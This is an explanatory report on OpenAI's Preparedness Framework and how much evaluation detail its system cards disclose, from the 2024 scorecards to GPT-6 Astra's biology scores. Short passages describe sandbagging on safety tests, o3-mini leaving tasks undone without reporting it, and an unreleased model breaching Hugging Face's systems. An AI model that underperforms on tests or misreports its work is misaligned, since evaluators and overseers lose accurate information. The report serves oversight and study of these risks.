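# How much evaluation detail OpenAI publishes about the severe risks of its models

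## What does OpenAI promise to publish about its risk decisions?

OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes a system card when it releases a major AI model. The card is a document about the model's safety testing and safeguards. Its preparedness section covers severe risks, such as whether the model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computer networks. In this section, OpenAI reports what it tested, how dangerous it judged the model's abilities, and what protections it added. System cards are web pages, and OpenAI sometimes edits them after release. The card that OpenAI (2026) published in September for GPT-6 Astra has a change log with one entry for updated alignment tests (tests of whether the model behaves as intended) and another, a week later, for a new appendix on a line of always-on agents.

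The Preparedness Framework sets the rules for the preparedness section. It is OpenAI's policy for deciding whether a model's capabilities could cause severe harm and, if so, what safeguards the model needs. OpenAI wrote the policy itself and can amend it. The first version appeared in 2023. Version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), is dated 15 April 2025. OpenAI says the system card for its reasoning model o3 was the first released under this version.

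### Three categories, two levels

In a footnote, OpenAI defines severe harm as harm that kills or gravely injures people in the thousands, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. The company set the threshold this high so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size. A model that helped many small-time fraudsters could do considerable damage and still fall far below the threshold. OpenAI deals with such harms in other parts of its safety work.

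The framework applies to a short list of capabilities that OpenAI calls Tracked Categories and measures at each covered release. To get on the list, a capability must create a risk that meets five criteria. There has to be a plausible causal path to severe harm, and OpenAI has to be able to measure the capability. The harm must be severe in the sense just given. It must also be "net new", which means that nobody could have brought it about on the same scale or at the same cost with the tools of 2021. Finally, it must strike at once or leave no feasible remedy. Persuasion, which OpenAI had tracked under the first version, dropped out in version 2 because it did not fit these criteria. Three categories remain, each with two levels, High and Critical. (Version 2 also did away with the Low and Medium levels.)

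| Tracked Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | The model gives novices with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, in creating a known threat | The model enables an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or runs the whole process of making a biological threat through connected equipment with no human involved |
| Cybersecurity | The model removes bottlenecks to large-scale attacks, either by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and use of serious vulnerabilities | The model finds and exploits unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened critical systems without human help, or devises and carries out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal |
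| AI self-improvement | The model's effect equals that of giving every OpenAI researcher a very able mid-career engineer as an assistant, measured against 2024 | The model fully automates AI research: it works as a superhuman research scientist, or it produces a new model generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, for several months running |

High generally means a significant increase in existing dangers, and Critical means a new kind of danger with no ready precedent. A model that reaches High must have adequate safeguards before OpenAI deploys it. A model that reaches Critical must have them during development too, even if OpenAI doesn't plan to release it. At High, OpenAI requires both security controls, such as limits on who can access the model, and protections against misuse for biology and cybersecurity, but only security controls for self-improvement.

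These levels describe what people could do with a model, or what the model could do by itself, rather than test scores. OpenAI does not state how many novices a model would have to help, or how likely they would have to be to succeed, for its help to count as "meaningful", and "reasonably hardened" is similarly imprecise. Somebody therefore has to decide whether a given set of results amounts to High or Critical. This decision is the determination, and most of the procedure in version 2 is for making it and acting on it.

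### From test scores to a release decision

OpenAI first determines whether a release falls under the framework. The framework covers every frontier model OpenAI plans to deploy externally, agents that substantially advance the frontier (including important ones that only its own staff use), and significant changes in how people can use an existing model, such as the release of its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. It covers minor updates only if they bring an unexpectedly large jump in capability. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG), a group of leaders from across OpenAI who oversee the framework, decides unclear cases.

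A covered model then goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. These tests use proxies for dangerous abilities. For example, questions about troubleshooting laboratory work stand in for the ability to help a novice through a real weapons project. Each test has an indicative threshold, a score OpenAI chose in advance as a sign that the model may have reached a capability level. OpenAI tries to measure what a determined attacker could extract, so it runs the model at its highest settings, with the best available supporting software, and in a version that almost never refuses on safety grounds. This may require a separate helpful-only model, trained not to refuse. OpenAI still regards the result of any single round of testing as a lower bound on what the model might do in the world, because users keep finding better ways to draw out its abilities.

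Automated tests can mislead, so OpenAI can check them against slower "deep dives". These include attempts by human experts to get dangerous help from the model, laboratory studies, and assessments by outside evaluators. Deep dives are optional, and the SAG asks for one when it wants more evidence.

OpenAI puts the automated results, and anything that affects how to read them, into an internal document called the Capabilities Report. The SAG reviews it and can conclude that the model has crossed a threshold, conclude that it has not, or call for a deep dive. If the scores stayed below their indicative thresholds, the group may stop there. Scores above the indicative thresholds are not enough to show that the model has crossed a threshold, because the determination also reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence", including how sound the tests were.

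OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a companion document written a year later for California and European Union law, explains the asymmetry more plainly. Some tests can help rule out that a model has reached a new level, but passing them does not prove that the model has reached it. OpenAI adds that it has sometimes treated models as over a threshold without direct evidence, because it could not rule this out. A "High" determination can therefore rest on either a demonstration of dangerous ability or a failure to rule it out, and readers need to know which.

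OpenAI made both stages public for Astra. On 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), it announced that, based on recent test results and expert assessments, it could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in the model, which was then unreleased. By 1 September, OpenAI had gathered more evidence and said in *Path to Astra* that it now believed the model met the threshold. It had begun treating Astra more strictly before reaching the firmer finding, as one would hope from a cautious reading of the rules.

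When a model reaches High or Critical, OpenAI prepares a second internal document, the Safeguards Report, which describes the protections planned for the release, how well they work and what risk remains. The SAG considers this report along with the model's capability level and the risk that other companies' models already pose. It can recommend deployment, ask for more testing of the safeguards, or find them inadequate and propose different conditions, such as a narrower release. Its standard is whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, but Version 2 gives no numerical threshold. OpenAI lists examples of measures that could count, including resistance to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) and monitoring that catches abusers in time, but warns that these are illustrations and should not be read as a checklist.

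The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) makes a recommendation, but the final decision belongs to OpenAI Leadership, which the framework defines as the chief executive or someone the chief executive designates. Leadership appoints the SAG's members and chair and may reject its advice. It may also decide without the SAG, which under the framework cannot "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee oversees leadership and can review decisions and demand information, and the board can reverse a decision where necessary. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group that considers OpenAI's corporate restructuring a major loss for the public, writes that the committee "supposedly has an effective approval right" over the company's actions, including the power to halt a release. The framework does not commit OpenAI to telling the public when the committee uses such a power or has considered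 using it.

Anyone who wants to check a release decision from outside is thus dealing with three judgements, and it helps to keep them apart:

- What did the model score, and under what conditions?
- Do those scores, with the other evidence, amount to High or Critical?
- If they do, are the safeguards good enough?

An error in the score, the determination or the safeguards could make the decision wrong, even if the other two were sound. Each also needs different evidence. Test results bear directly on the score, but the determination needs an argument connecting a proxy to a real danger, and the safeguards need evidence of how they hold up under attack.

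### The disclosure clause

OpenAI makes its main promise to the public in a single paragraph in section 5.2 of the framework. It promises to release information about its results for "major deployments", including the scope of the testing, the capability evaluations for each Tracked Category, its reasoning for deploying, and any other context about the model that was "decisive in the decision to deploy". If the model is beyond a High threshold, OpenAI will also include information about the safeguards it has put in place.

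However, OpenAI may redact or summarise its disclosures about results and safeguards "where necessary, such as to protect intellectual property or safety". The safety ground covers information hazards, meaning true information whose publication could help someone cause harm. A detailed account of how a model solved a virology problem might be one. The intellectual-property ground protects the company's commercial interests. The words "such as" make these two grounds examples, so OpenAI may also redact for other reasons. OpenAI decides what is necessary, and the clause doesn't require it to mark where it has cut something, give the reason, or let an outsider confirm that the cut was justified.

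OpenAI commits most firmly to publishing scores. A reader can expect some account of what OpenAI tested and some result in every Tracked Category. But "capability evaluations" is a loose term that could mean a full set of results with the indicative threshold beside each one, or a chart and a sentence. OpenAI does not commit to publishing the thresholds at all.

OpenAI makes a weaker commitment to explain how it determines a model's capability level. It promises to publish its reasoning "for the deployment decision", so it could explain why a release was acceptable without explaining why it placed the model at High and not at Critical. The two explanations differ for the more dangerous models, where a reader would most want both. For a model below High, they are nearly the same, because the low capability is itself the reason for release.

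OpenAI promises to publish information about the safeguards it has implemented. This promise does not mention evidence of how well the safeguards work or an estimate of the remaining risk, although the SAG receives both.

OpenAI does not promise to publish the Capabilities Report or the Safeguards Report. It promises to publish information about results, which it can do without releasing any part of either document. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the plain-language announcement of version 2, similarly says that the company will continue to publish its "Preparedness findings with each frontier model release". OpenAI is somewhat more open internally. It documents the SAG's decisions and reasoning, and employees may ask for a summary of the test results and the group's recommendation, with limits for highly sensitive information.

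OpenAI does not define a "major" deployment. It promises to test significant agents that only its staff use, but does not seem to promise to publish the results. For its Research Categories, which are capabilities that it studies but does not yet track, OpenAI promises only to share summaries of its findings "where feasible". One of these categories is sandbagging, a model's ability and tendency to perform differently on safety tests than it would in real conditions. Sandbagging could make every published score too low, so readers would need OpenAI's findings on it to trust the test results that OpenAI more firmly promises to publish.

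The framework contains two other commitments to publish. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable protections, OpenAI may relax its own requirements, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change, judges that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk, and keeps its safeguards stricter than the rival's. OpenAI also lists public summaries of security audit findings among its security practices for High models.

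### Changes since April 2025

The *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026 did not replace the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2026) described in the announcement as still "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. The new document sets a much lower threshold for harm, more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and adds harmful manipulation and loss of control to the risks covered. Under it, OpenAI records its assessments in model reports that the two legal regimes require, and publishes "details of these assessments in system cards or in other reporting" at launch. The framework therefore gives system cards a place in legal compliance, but it is no more specific about what they must contain.

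OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). This came after one of its unreleased models had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's own post of the same day, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), used milder language, saying that the company "will evolve" the framework to bring together its safeguards across training and deployment. The post also said that OpenAI intends to involve outside organisations and share more of what it learns, but it proposed no new wording for the disclosure clause.

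Six weeks later the work was still unfinished. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September 2026, offered early guidelines for safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments about risk like those used in aviation and nuclear power. It also said the company was "working on a framework to codify these practices". The posts on OpenAI's *Safety* news page from 7 October to 9 November include an updated specification of how its models should behave, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, is an explanatory post about containment, monitoring and safeguards from training to release. None of these shows any sign of a version 3, and the April 2025 clause appears to remain the current wording.

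The delay matters most for Critical models. In version 2 of the framework, OpenAI wrote that it had no such model and expected to update the framework before it had one. It had not yet worked out what safeguards a Critical model would need, and its stated rule was to halt further development until it had specified them. Astra later reached the Critical level. OpenAI announced the stronger safeguards this required in a blog post, which still linked to the April 2025 version of the framework. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records the model's release two days later.

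## What did the scorecard tables show, and what replaced them?

Until April 2025, OpenAI published ratings of its major models on a four-step scale of risk. The scale came from the first version of the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI (2023) released as a beta on 18 December 2023. It included a scorecard, where OpenAI committed to showing its current view of the risk in four categories: cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; and model autonomy, which included a model's ability to acquire resources, copy itself and carry out AI research.

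### The scorecard in the beta framework

OpenAI defined four levels for each category: Low, Medium, High and Critical. In cybersecurity, a Low model helped attackers only with side tasks such as translation. A Medium model made skilled operators much faster at the central tasks of an attack, and OpenAI suggested halving the time as one possible measure. A High model could develop valuable exploits against hardened targets without human help, or carry out a whole operation from a detailed plan. In persuasion, a Medium model could write content about as convincing as an ordinary newspaper op-ed, and a Critical model could persuade almost anyone to act against their own interests. OpenAI called the thresholds for Medium and above speculative and expected to revise them.

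The scorecard had room for two ratings in each category. The pre-mitigation rating described the model without safety measures, including versions that OpenAI had specially trained for the misuse in question. The post-mitigation rating described the model with its safety measures in place. OpenAI tied its main rules to these ratings:

- It could deploy a model only if the post-mitigation rating was Medium or below.
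- It could develop a model further only if the post-mitigation rating was High or below.
- It had to tighten security around any model with a pre-mitigation rating of High or Critical.

So OpenAI could release a model rated High before safeguards, as long as the safeguards brought the rating down to Medium. The post-mitigation rating was in effect a published, one-word estimate of the remaining risk.

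OpenAI also planned for its preparedness team to update the scorecard regularly and to rerun the tests whenever effective compute, a measure that combines computing power with better algorithms, had more than doubled. Independent third parties would audit the evaluations by reproducing the findings or reviewing the methods. In practice, the ratings appeared in the system cards for individual models.

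### The ratings from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5

When OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024, it told the public only that the model did not score above Medium in any category. Readers could not tell whether each rating was Low or Medium, and critics complained that OpenAI had promised a rating per category in its framework. In late July OpenAI added a short "scorecard" to the release page, but it gave only an overall rating of Medium, before and after mitigation. The overall rating was the highest in any category, so readers still could not tell where the risk lay. In August, almost three months after the release, OpenAI published the system card, which rated GPT-4o Medium for persuasion and Low for everything else.

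Later cards gave the category ratings at release. OpenAI rated o1, its first full reasoning model, in December 2024 (OpenAI, 2024). It published the card for o3-mini, a smaller model strong at coding, on 31 January 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) and the card for GPT-4.5 on 27 February (OpenAI, 2025).

| Model | Persuasion | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Cybersecurity | Model autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
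| GPT-4o | Medium | Low | Low | Low |
| o1 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| o3-mini | Medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| GPT-4.5 | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |

A newcomer to the field could learn from this table in a few seconds that during 2024 OpenAI's models had become more useful to someone planning a biological attack, that none of the four models gave much help with hacking, and that o3-mini was unusual in being able to work by itself.

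The ratings summarized longer evidence. OpenAI's preparedness team used "indicators" to map test scores to risk levels, and the Safety Advisory Group reviewed the results and set the level. If a score met or came near an indicator threshold, the group looked more closely before deciding. The indicative thresholds of version 2 work similarly. Below each rating, the cards gave a reason in a sentence or two, followed by the scores. For o1's Low rating in cybersecurity, for example, OpenAI reported results on capture-the-flag challenges, which are hacking puzzles that involve finding a hidden piece of text in a deliberately vulnerable system. Given 12 attempts at each puzzle, o1 solved 46% of the high-school set and 13% of each of the collegiate and professional sets, no better than its predecessor, o1-preview. OpenAI marked all the category ratings "Score unchanged from o1-preview", so readers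 could compare them without the earlier card.

For both o1 and o3-mini, the Safety Advisory Group gave the same ratings after mitigation as before, "to err on the side of caution". This was prudent, but it meant that readers couldn't use the post-mitigation ratings to judge how well the safeguards worked. Both versions of o3-mini got a Medium, for example, even though OpenAI reported in the model's card that the released version reliably refused long-form questions about making biological weapons, while the version without safety training answered them well.

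### How o3-mini reached Medium

The o3-mini rating for autonomy is a good test of how much the old format disclosed, because it was the first Medium in that category and the evidence for it was mixed. OpenAI based the higher rating on SWE-bench Verified, in which a model must fix real software problems without seeing the tests that will check its work. Using tools OpenAI had built for editing and debugging files, o3-mini solved 61% of the problems, compared with 48% for o1, the previous best.

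The comparison was somewhat uneven because OpenAI had tested o1 with older and simpler supporting software. With that software, the launch version of o3-mini solved only 39%, fewer than o1. The 61% came from a slightly earlier checkpoint (a saved state of the model during training). On other tests o3-mini did poorly, including machine-learning competitions, where it did worse than o1-preview. It scored 0% when OpenAI asked it to reproduce code changes that OpenAI engineers had made, apparently because it kept calling a tool that did not exist. OpenAI also inspected the runs in which o3-mini seemed to have passed tests of its ability to acquire resources, and found that the model had left major parts of the tasks undone without reporting it.

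OpenAI was right to count the higher figure, even though a sceptic could argue that the Medium rating was due as much to better tools as to the model. The framework covers what a determined user could get out of a model, and such a user would also have good tools. More importantly, the scorecard gave readers enough detail to have this argument. The rating drew attention to a change, the stated reason identified the test responsible, and the scores below it showed how strong the evidence was. Under version 2, a model that changed in this way would have been below High both before and after.

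### What version 2 removed

Version 2 dropped the Low and Medium levels, the persuasion category, and the paired ratings before and after mitigation. It also removed radiological and nuclear threats from the category they had shared with biology and chemistry, and narrowed model autonomy to AI self-improvement. OpenAI (2025) published the first card under the new rules, for o3 and o4-mini, on 16 April. Its single verdict, covering both models and all three categories, is that the models "do not reach the High threshold".

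This card repeated findings from earlier cards but no longer assigned them risk levels. In the cards for o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5, OpenAI had found that the model could help specialists plan how to recreate an existing biological threat, and had added that this "meets our medium risk threshold". For o3 and o4-mini, it kept the finding but omitted the remark about the threshold. The self-improvement summary changed in the same way. OpenAI had written of o3-mini that its ability to carry out well-specified coding tasks "elevates it to Medium". It found the same ability in the new models, again based on SWE-bench Verified, but assigned it no level.

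OpenAI said it dropped Low and Medium because the two levels had played no operational part in its preparedness work. This is largely correct as a description of the rules, since under the beta framework OpenAI could deploy Low and Medium models on the same terms. Many readers at the time were also more interested in how close a model had come to High, and a Medium rating could mean anything from just above Low to just short of High.

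The case against the change rests partly on OpenAI's own system cards. In the o1 card, OpenAI wrote that it had enhanced its monitoring for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks "given their Medium designation", and it wrote much the same in the o3-mini card. So the lower levels did affect the company's actions, even if no rule required it. OpenAI might have increased the monitoring anyway, but at the time it gave the Medium designation as its reason.

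OpenAI also explained the purpose of the finer scale in the beta framework, writing that monitoring gradations of risk would help it "get in front of escalating threats" and fit its protections to them. Early warning is useful to outsiders too. A government that wants to prepare hospitals or software suppliers for more capable models gains little from learning of a High rating when the model is already on sale. Seeing a category move from Low to Medium would have given it some notice.

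The critics seem to have the better argument on this point. In explaining why it no longer needed the lower levels itself, OpenAI did not address the scorecard's role in informing the public.

In the o3 and o4-mini card, however, OpenAI said that several biology tests showed its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known threats, and that it expected models to cross the High threshold soon. This was a better warning than another Medium rating would have been. But under the old scorecard, OpenAI had to rate every model in every category, whereas it can choose whether to include a warning like this.

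In cybersecurity, o3-mini had solved 21% of professional capture-the-flag challenges, and OpenAI reported 59% for o3. It noted that both new models were more capable than earlier ones at running cyber operations alone, but judged that they fell short of High. The card doesn't show whether o3 would have been the first of these models to rise from Low to Medium. The beta framework had defined Medium by how much time a model saves a skilled attacker, which scores on these challenges don't measure. Rating o3 would therefore have required someone to judge whether it reached Medium, and version 2 of the framework no longer required that judgement.

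### From ratings to prose

After April 2025, OpenAI stated its determinations in sentences. In the card for GPT-5, for example, OpenAI wrote that it had "decided to treat" the model's reasoning version as High in biology and chemistry. This wording leaves open whether OpenAI had proof of High capability or could not rule it out. The old ratings left less room for this kind of caution, which readers of a modern card have to look for in the surrounding text.

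OpenAI has also moved the cards to a website of their own, which carries full system cards, updates and addenda. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), published there on 9 July, shows how the format had developed. It covers three models, called Sol, Terra and Luna in descending order of capability. It opens with the determinations and then lists the six most important points in plain language. One of these explains more to a reader without technical training than the word "Medium" did: Sol and Terra could find vulnerabilities and pieces of exploits but, in OpenAI's tests, could not carry out attacks on hardened targets from start to finish by themselves.

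The same card also improves on older ones by showing a curve of the model's performance at different levels of reasoning effort (how much the model thinks before it answers) instead of a single score. This helps because a model's danger depends partly on how much computing time an attacker is willing to pay for. The web page also has a change log, and OpenAI dates later additions in the text, so readers can tell what it disclosed at launch and what it disclosed afterward. For example, a passage on automated attacks against the model is labeled "Added August 3, 2026", almost four weeks after publication. By contrast, outsiders used archived copies to work out when OpenAI added the scorecard to the GPT-4o release page in 2024.

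By the time of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the prose summary had become a separate document, a safety overview that OpenAI published on its main website as well as at the head of the system card. The evidence behind the Critical determination had also changed. Before release, OpenAI described it as a combination of expert assessments with public and private automated benchmarks. A table of scores covers only part of this evidence, but a table of levels would have suited it well enough, since the Safety Advisory Group always had to exercise judgement.

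Some cards now also group the tests by purpose. In its August 2026 update to GPT-5.6, OpenAI listed its cybersecurity tests as relevant to High, relevant to Critical, or "Informational". The GPT-6.2 card similarly separates the tests used for the decision from "additional informational assessments". This is clearer than in the o1 and o3-mini cards, where OpenAI marked a few tests as "contextual" and left readers to guess how much each of the others had counted. But the most alarming or most up-to-date result may appear under the informational heading, where OpenAI does not have to explain why that result didn't change its determination.

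### What a short update contains

OpenAI changes its models often and does not write a full card each time. In November 2026, the front page of its *Deployment safety* site listed an October update for GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna and a separate addendum for Luna dated 29 October. It listed GPT-6.1 Terra as an addendum to the card for Astra, a different model. Anyone who wants the full record of one model may therefore have to combine several documents, perhaps including some listed under another model's name.

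OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) update of 6 August introduced new versions of Sol and Luna for ChatGPT, while users of its coding product, Codex, stayed on the July versions. OpenAI kept the same names and distinguished the versions by month, so an undated score for "GPT-5.6 Sol" could refer to either one.

This update is short, at 28 pages, and gives scores for some categories but only conclusions for others.

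| Tracked Category | Determination | Evidence in the August update |
|---|---|---|
| Biological and chemical | High, below Critical | New results on six tests, each with its indicative threshold; OpenAI did not run a seventh |
| Cybersecurity | High, below Critical | New results on capture-the-flag challenges, on real web vulnerabilities and in simulated networks; no result for the one test listed under Critical |
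| AI self-improvement | Below High | No new tests |

The biological part is as detailed as in many complete cards. OpenAI reported how many tests exceeded their indicative thresholds and said that it combines the results by majority. It used this rule to explain why it had skipped the seventh test. Two of the three tests for Critical had already come out below their thresholds, so the third could not change the outcome. That reasoning is sound for the determination, but the July version of Sol had come closest to its threshold on the skipped test, with 0.529 against 0.600, so this was the test where readers would most have wanted to see whether the score had changed. For the two Critical tests it ran, OpenAI gave results for Sol but not for Luna, although the conclusion covers both models.

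In cybersecurity, the evidence supports rating the models High much better than it supports not rating them Critical. Sol solved 97% of the capture-the-flag challenges and passed OpenAI's threshold for finding and exploiting flaws in web applications. For Critical, OpenAI listed a test called VulnLMP, in which a model looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software and tries to build working exploits, but it gave no result for this test or for the three it had labelled informational. OpenAI said it placed the models below Critical because their measured capabilities were similar to those of the July versions, which were also below Critical. It added that it had tested near-final versions of the models and had done no new training to advance cyber abilities between those and the final versions.

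The self-improvement part is a single sentence, which mentions only Sol. OpenAI did not run the tests, because Sol had capabilities similar to the July version's "across several intelligence evaluations", which it did not name there. OpenAI gives a conclusion and a reason, and the reason is plausible for a minor revision made a month after a full round of testing. But if OpenAI made ten such revisions in a row and compared each with the one before, small gains could add up without ever prompting a test. Readers would be safer if OpenAI always compared a new version with the last fully tested one, as it did here.

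The update refers readers to the July card for threat models and most of the detail about safeguards, but it includes new scores for how often the models refuse dangerous biological and cyber requests.

### Whether the detail fell

The number of tests fell for chemical and biological threats but rose for cybersecurity. The o3-mini card lists ten chemical and biological evaluations and three for radiological and nuclear threats. Less than three months later, the o3 and o4-mini card lists four, all of them biological. The August 2026 update lists seven. For cybersecurity, the o1, o3-mini and GPT-4.5 cards rely on capture-the-flag challenges alone. In April 2025 OpenAI added two simulated networks and described, step by step, the route an attacker would have to take through each. The August 2026 update has results for thirteen such scenarios. Self-improvement had five tests in both January and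 April 2025, but only three of them were the same.

The kind of evidence changed more than the amount. For o3-mini, OpenAI had 46 biology experts compare the model's answers with those of human specialists, and seven experts worked with the model for a week. Ten specialists in nuclear and radiological weapons also held 123 conversations with a version that did not refuse, and rated each one on the framework's own scale. They initially rated eight conversations High, but further experts lowered all eight to Medium or Low. The biological section of the o3 and o4-mini card has no counterpart to any of these studies. It consists of question sets, and uses human experts only as a baseline for the scores. The loss of the nuclear and radiological exercise matters because it had people outside OpenAI apply the framework's definitions to what the model said, which connected its answers to the level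 OpenAI assigned. It also let the public see how often those experts disagreed.

However, readers can now see more of how OpenAI gets from a biological score to a decision. For o3-mini, OpenAI reported that the model had either doubled GPT-4o's pass rate or exceeded 20% on four stages of making a weapon. This looks like an indicator threshold, but OpenAI did not say whether it was one. In the August 2026 update, OpenAI names the threshold for each biological test, explains where the number came from, and links it to High or Critical. Readers can therefore check the score against the threshold, though the value of that comparison depends on the test.

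OpenAI publishes fewer judgements than it did in 2024, but more about the tests themselves, and its explanations are easier to read. It has dropped most of the rating scale, no longer rates the risk that remains after safeguards, and has removed two kinds of threat from the preparedness section. The added detail and easier explanations help readers who want to study one model closely. The changes are worst for readers who want to know, without reading thirty pages, whether this year's models are more dangerous than last year's.

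### Following a score from one card to the next

Such a reader would find it difficult to follow the scores instead of the ratings. The capture-the-flag results, the longest series available, show why.

| Date of card | Model | High school | Collegiate | Professional | Challenges used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | o1 | 46% | 13% | 13% | Over 100 |
| January 2025 | o3-mini | 61% | 21% | 21% | Over 100, a few of them revised |
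| February 2025 | GPT-4.5 | 53% | 16% | 2% | Over 100 |
| April 2025 | o3 | 89% | 68% | 59% | Over 100 |
| August 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 97% | 63 that an earlier model had seldom solved |

The upward trend is real, and if anything the last row understates it, because OpenAI picked those 63 challenges for being hard for GPT-5.3 Codex. But the size of the gain between any two rows is uncertain. OpenAI warned as early as the o3-mini card that it had taken older models' scores from earlier cards, that it had since repaired some of the challenges, and that the old figures were "for reference only".

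OpenAI sometimes keeps a test's questions but changes how the answers are scored. Every card since o1 has included a virology test with 350 questions from SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation. In the early cards, the model chose one answer from several. In the August 2026 update, it has to select every true statement and no false ones, so scores from before and after the change can't be compared. Missing results can also shift averages. In the simulated networks, the August version of Sol has a combined pass rate of 83.3% (ten of twelve scenarios), against 92.3% for GPT-5.5 (twelve of thirteen). OpenAI has no result for Sol in one of the thirteen scenarios. Sol failed a scenario that GPT-5.5 had passed, but the gap between the percentages depends partly on the missing result.

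In the same update, OpenAI warns that scores from earlier cards "should generally not be considered directly comparable", because policies, graders and datasets change. The warning appears in the section on disallowed content such as hate and gore, but the reasons also apply to preparedness tests. OpenAI has run into this problem itself, explaining in the July card that it could not fairly check its earlier forecasts of GPT-5.5's behaviour because it had since rebuilt its forecasting method.

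Comparisons are safest within a single card, where OpenAI usually prints results for several older models beside the new one. Even these need some care, because OpenAI may have tested a more recent version of an older model than the one it originally described.

OpenAI has since retired its internal capture-the-flag set, CVE-Bench (the test of real web vulnerabilities) and OPQA (a set of questions about research problems that had held up its own staff). Retiring a test permanently ends its series of results. There is usually a good reason to do so, since a test that every new model passes can no longer distinguish between models. But tests tend to reach that point just when abilities are growing fastest, which is when readers would most want the series to continue.

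A retired test can still be informative if OpenAI described it well while it was in use. In April 2025, OpenAI introduced a deliberately easy scenario, a small simulated network in which the attacker had to find a password file, move to a second machine and exploit a flaw there to gain full control. No model it tested could complete the attack, even with hints. In August 2026, OpenAI said in a footnote that it had dropped a scenario of the same name because of "heavy saturation".

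## What does a biological test score against a threshold tell the reader?

OpenAI gives an indicative threshold beside each score more consistently in biology than in any other category. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports eight current biological tests, four for the High level and four for Critical, and final results for two tests that the company was retiring. Based on these results, OpenAI decided to treat Astra as High in the biological and chemical category, but not as Critical. None of the tests is about chemistry, so the scores give a reader no direct information about chemical weapons. OpenAI prioritizes biology because it considers biological threats potentially more severe, and it uses the biological results to set the level for the whole category.

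### Four tests of laboratory troubleshooting

The High level concerns help for novices who want to create a known threat. OpenAI hypothesises that one of the main obstacles for novices is a lack of practical laboratory skill, especially the ability to work out why an experiment failed, and tacit knowledge, which people learn by doing the work and seldom write down. The four High tests all measure these abilities through questions and answers.

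The virology test has 322 questions from SecureBio. Each describes a laboratory problem, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. The model must pick all the true statements and no others. The 36 virologists SecureBio recruited as a comparison averaged 22.1%. The expert at the 78th percentile scored 30.8%, which OpenAI rounds to 31% and uses as its estimate of the 80th percentile.

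ProtocolQA Open-Ended has 108 questions about common published procedures. The question writers put a serious error into each procedure and described the result, and the model has to explain in its own words how to fix the procedure. OpenAI removed the multiple-choice options from the original questions to make them harder and more realistic. The threshold of 54% is the 80th-percentile score among 19 scientists with PhDs and more than a year of laboratory experience.

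OpenAI built the tacit-knowledge test with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. Its 60 multiple-choice questions have four options each and cover all five stages of creating a biological threat. Some questions should be obscure to anyone who doesn't know people in the field, and others to anyone who hasn't tried the procedure. The threshold is 80%, the experts' consensus score, which OpenAI calculated by taking the most common expert answer to each question.

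TroubleshootingBench has 156 questions, three for each of 52 procedures. Scientists wrote out procedures they had used themselves, and had to change several steps of any that came from a publication, so a model cannot simply remember the answers from the internet. Twelve experts with PhDs took the test, and their 80th-percentile score was 36.4%.

| Test | Questions | Raw score | Refusal-adjusted score | Threshold |
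|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology troubleshooting | 322 | 55.78% | 63.11% | 31% |
| ProtocolQA Open-Ended | 108 | 41.36% | 45.37% | 54% |
| Tacit knowledge and troubleshooting | 60 | 63.33% | 90.00% | 80% |
| TroubleshootingBench | 156 | 48.44% | 63.46% | 36.4% |

The meaning of these thresholds is fairly clear. A model above the virology threshold outscored roughly four in five of the virologists who took the test, and Astra's raw score was two and a half times their average. The tacit-knowledge threshold is set differently and is probably stricter, because a group's most common answer tends to be right more often than a typical member's.

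The thresholds are reported with decimals, but they are not that precise. With twelve experts, the 80th percentile depends on the scores of one or two people near the top, and a different twelve might have moved it by several points. Astra's score was twelve points clear of the TroubleshootingBench threshold even before adjustment, so a small error in that threshold would not have changed the result.

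Differences between groups of experts may also explain why Astra missed the threshold for well-known published procedures but crossed the one for unpublished procedures. One might expect the reverse from a model trained on published text. Astra's raw scores on the two tests were only seven points apart, while the thresholds were almost eighteen points apart, so most of the contrast comes from how well the human experts did.

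### Counting refusals as correct

OpenAI trains its models to refuse some requests that could help with either research or weapons. If it marked those refusals as wrong answers, a model could look less capable because it refused more often. So OpenAI uses probes to identify refusals and counts them as successes, which gives what it calls a conservative upper bound on performance.

The adjustment makes the largest difference on the tacit-knowledge test. Astra's raw score of 63.33% on 60 questions means that it got 38 right. The adjusted score of 90% corresponds to 54, so OpenAI counted another 16 replies as correct. These were refusals or "safe completions", cautious replies that do not fully answer the question. The threshold is 80%, or 48 questions, so Astra exceeded it only because OpenAI counted these replies.

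Astra would have crossed the threshold if it had answered the 16 questions it declined and got ten of them right. Guessing among four options would have given it about four. It got 38 of the 44 questions it answered right, or 86%, and at that rate it would have got about 14 of the other 16. The adjusted result is therefore probably right, unless the declined questions were much harder than the others. They could have been, since a question sensitive enough to cause a refusal may also be more specialised.

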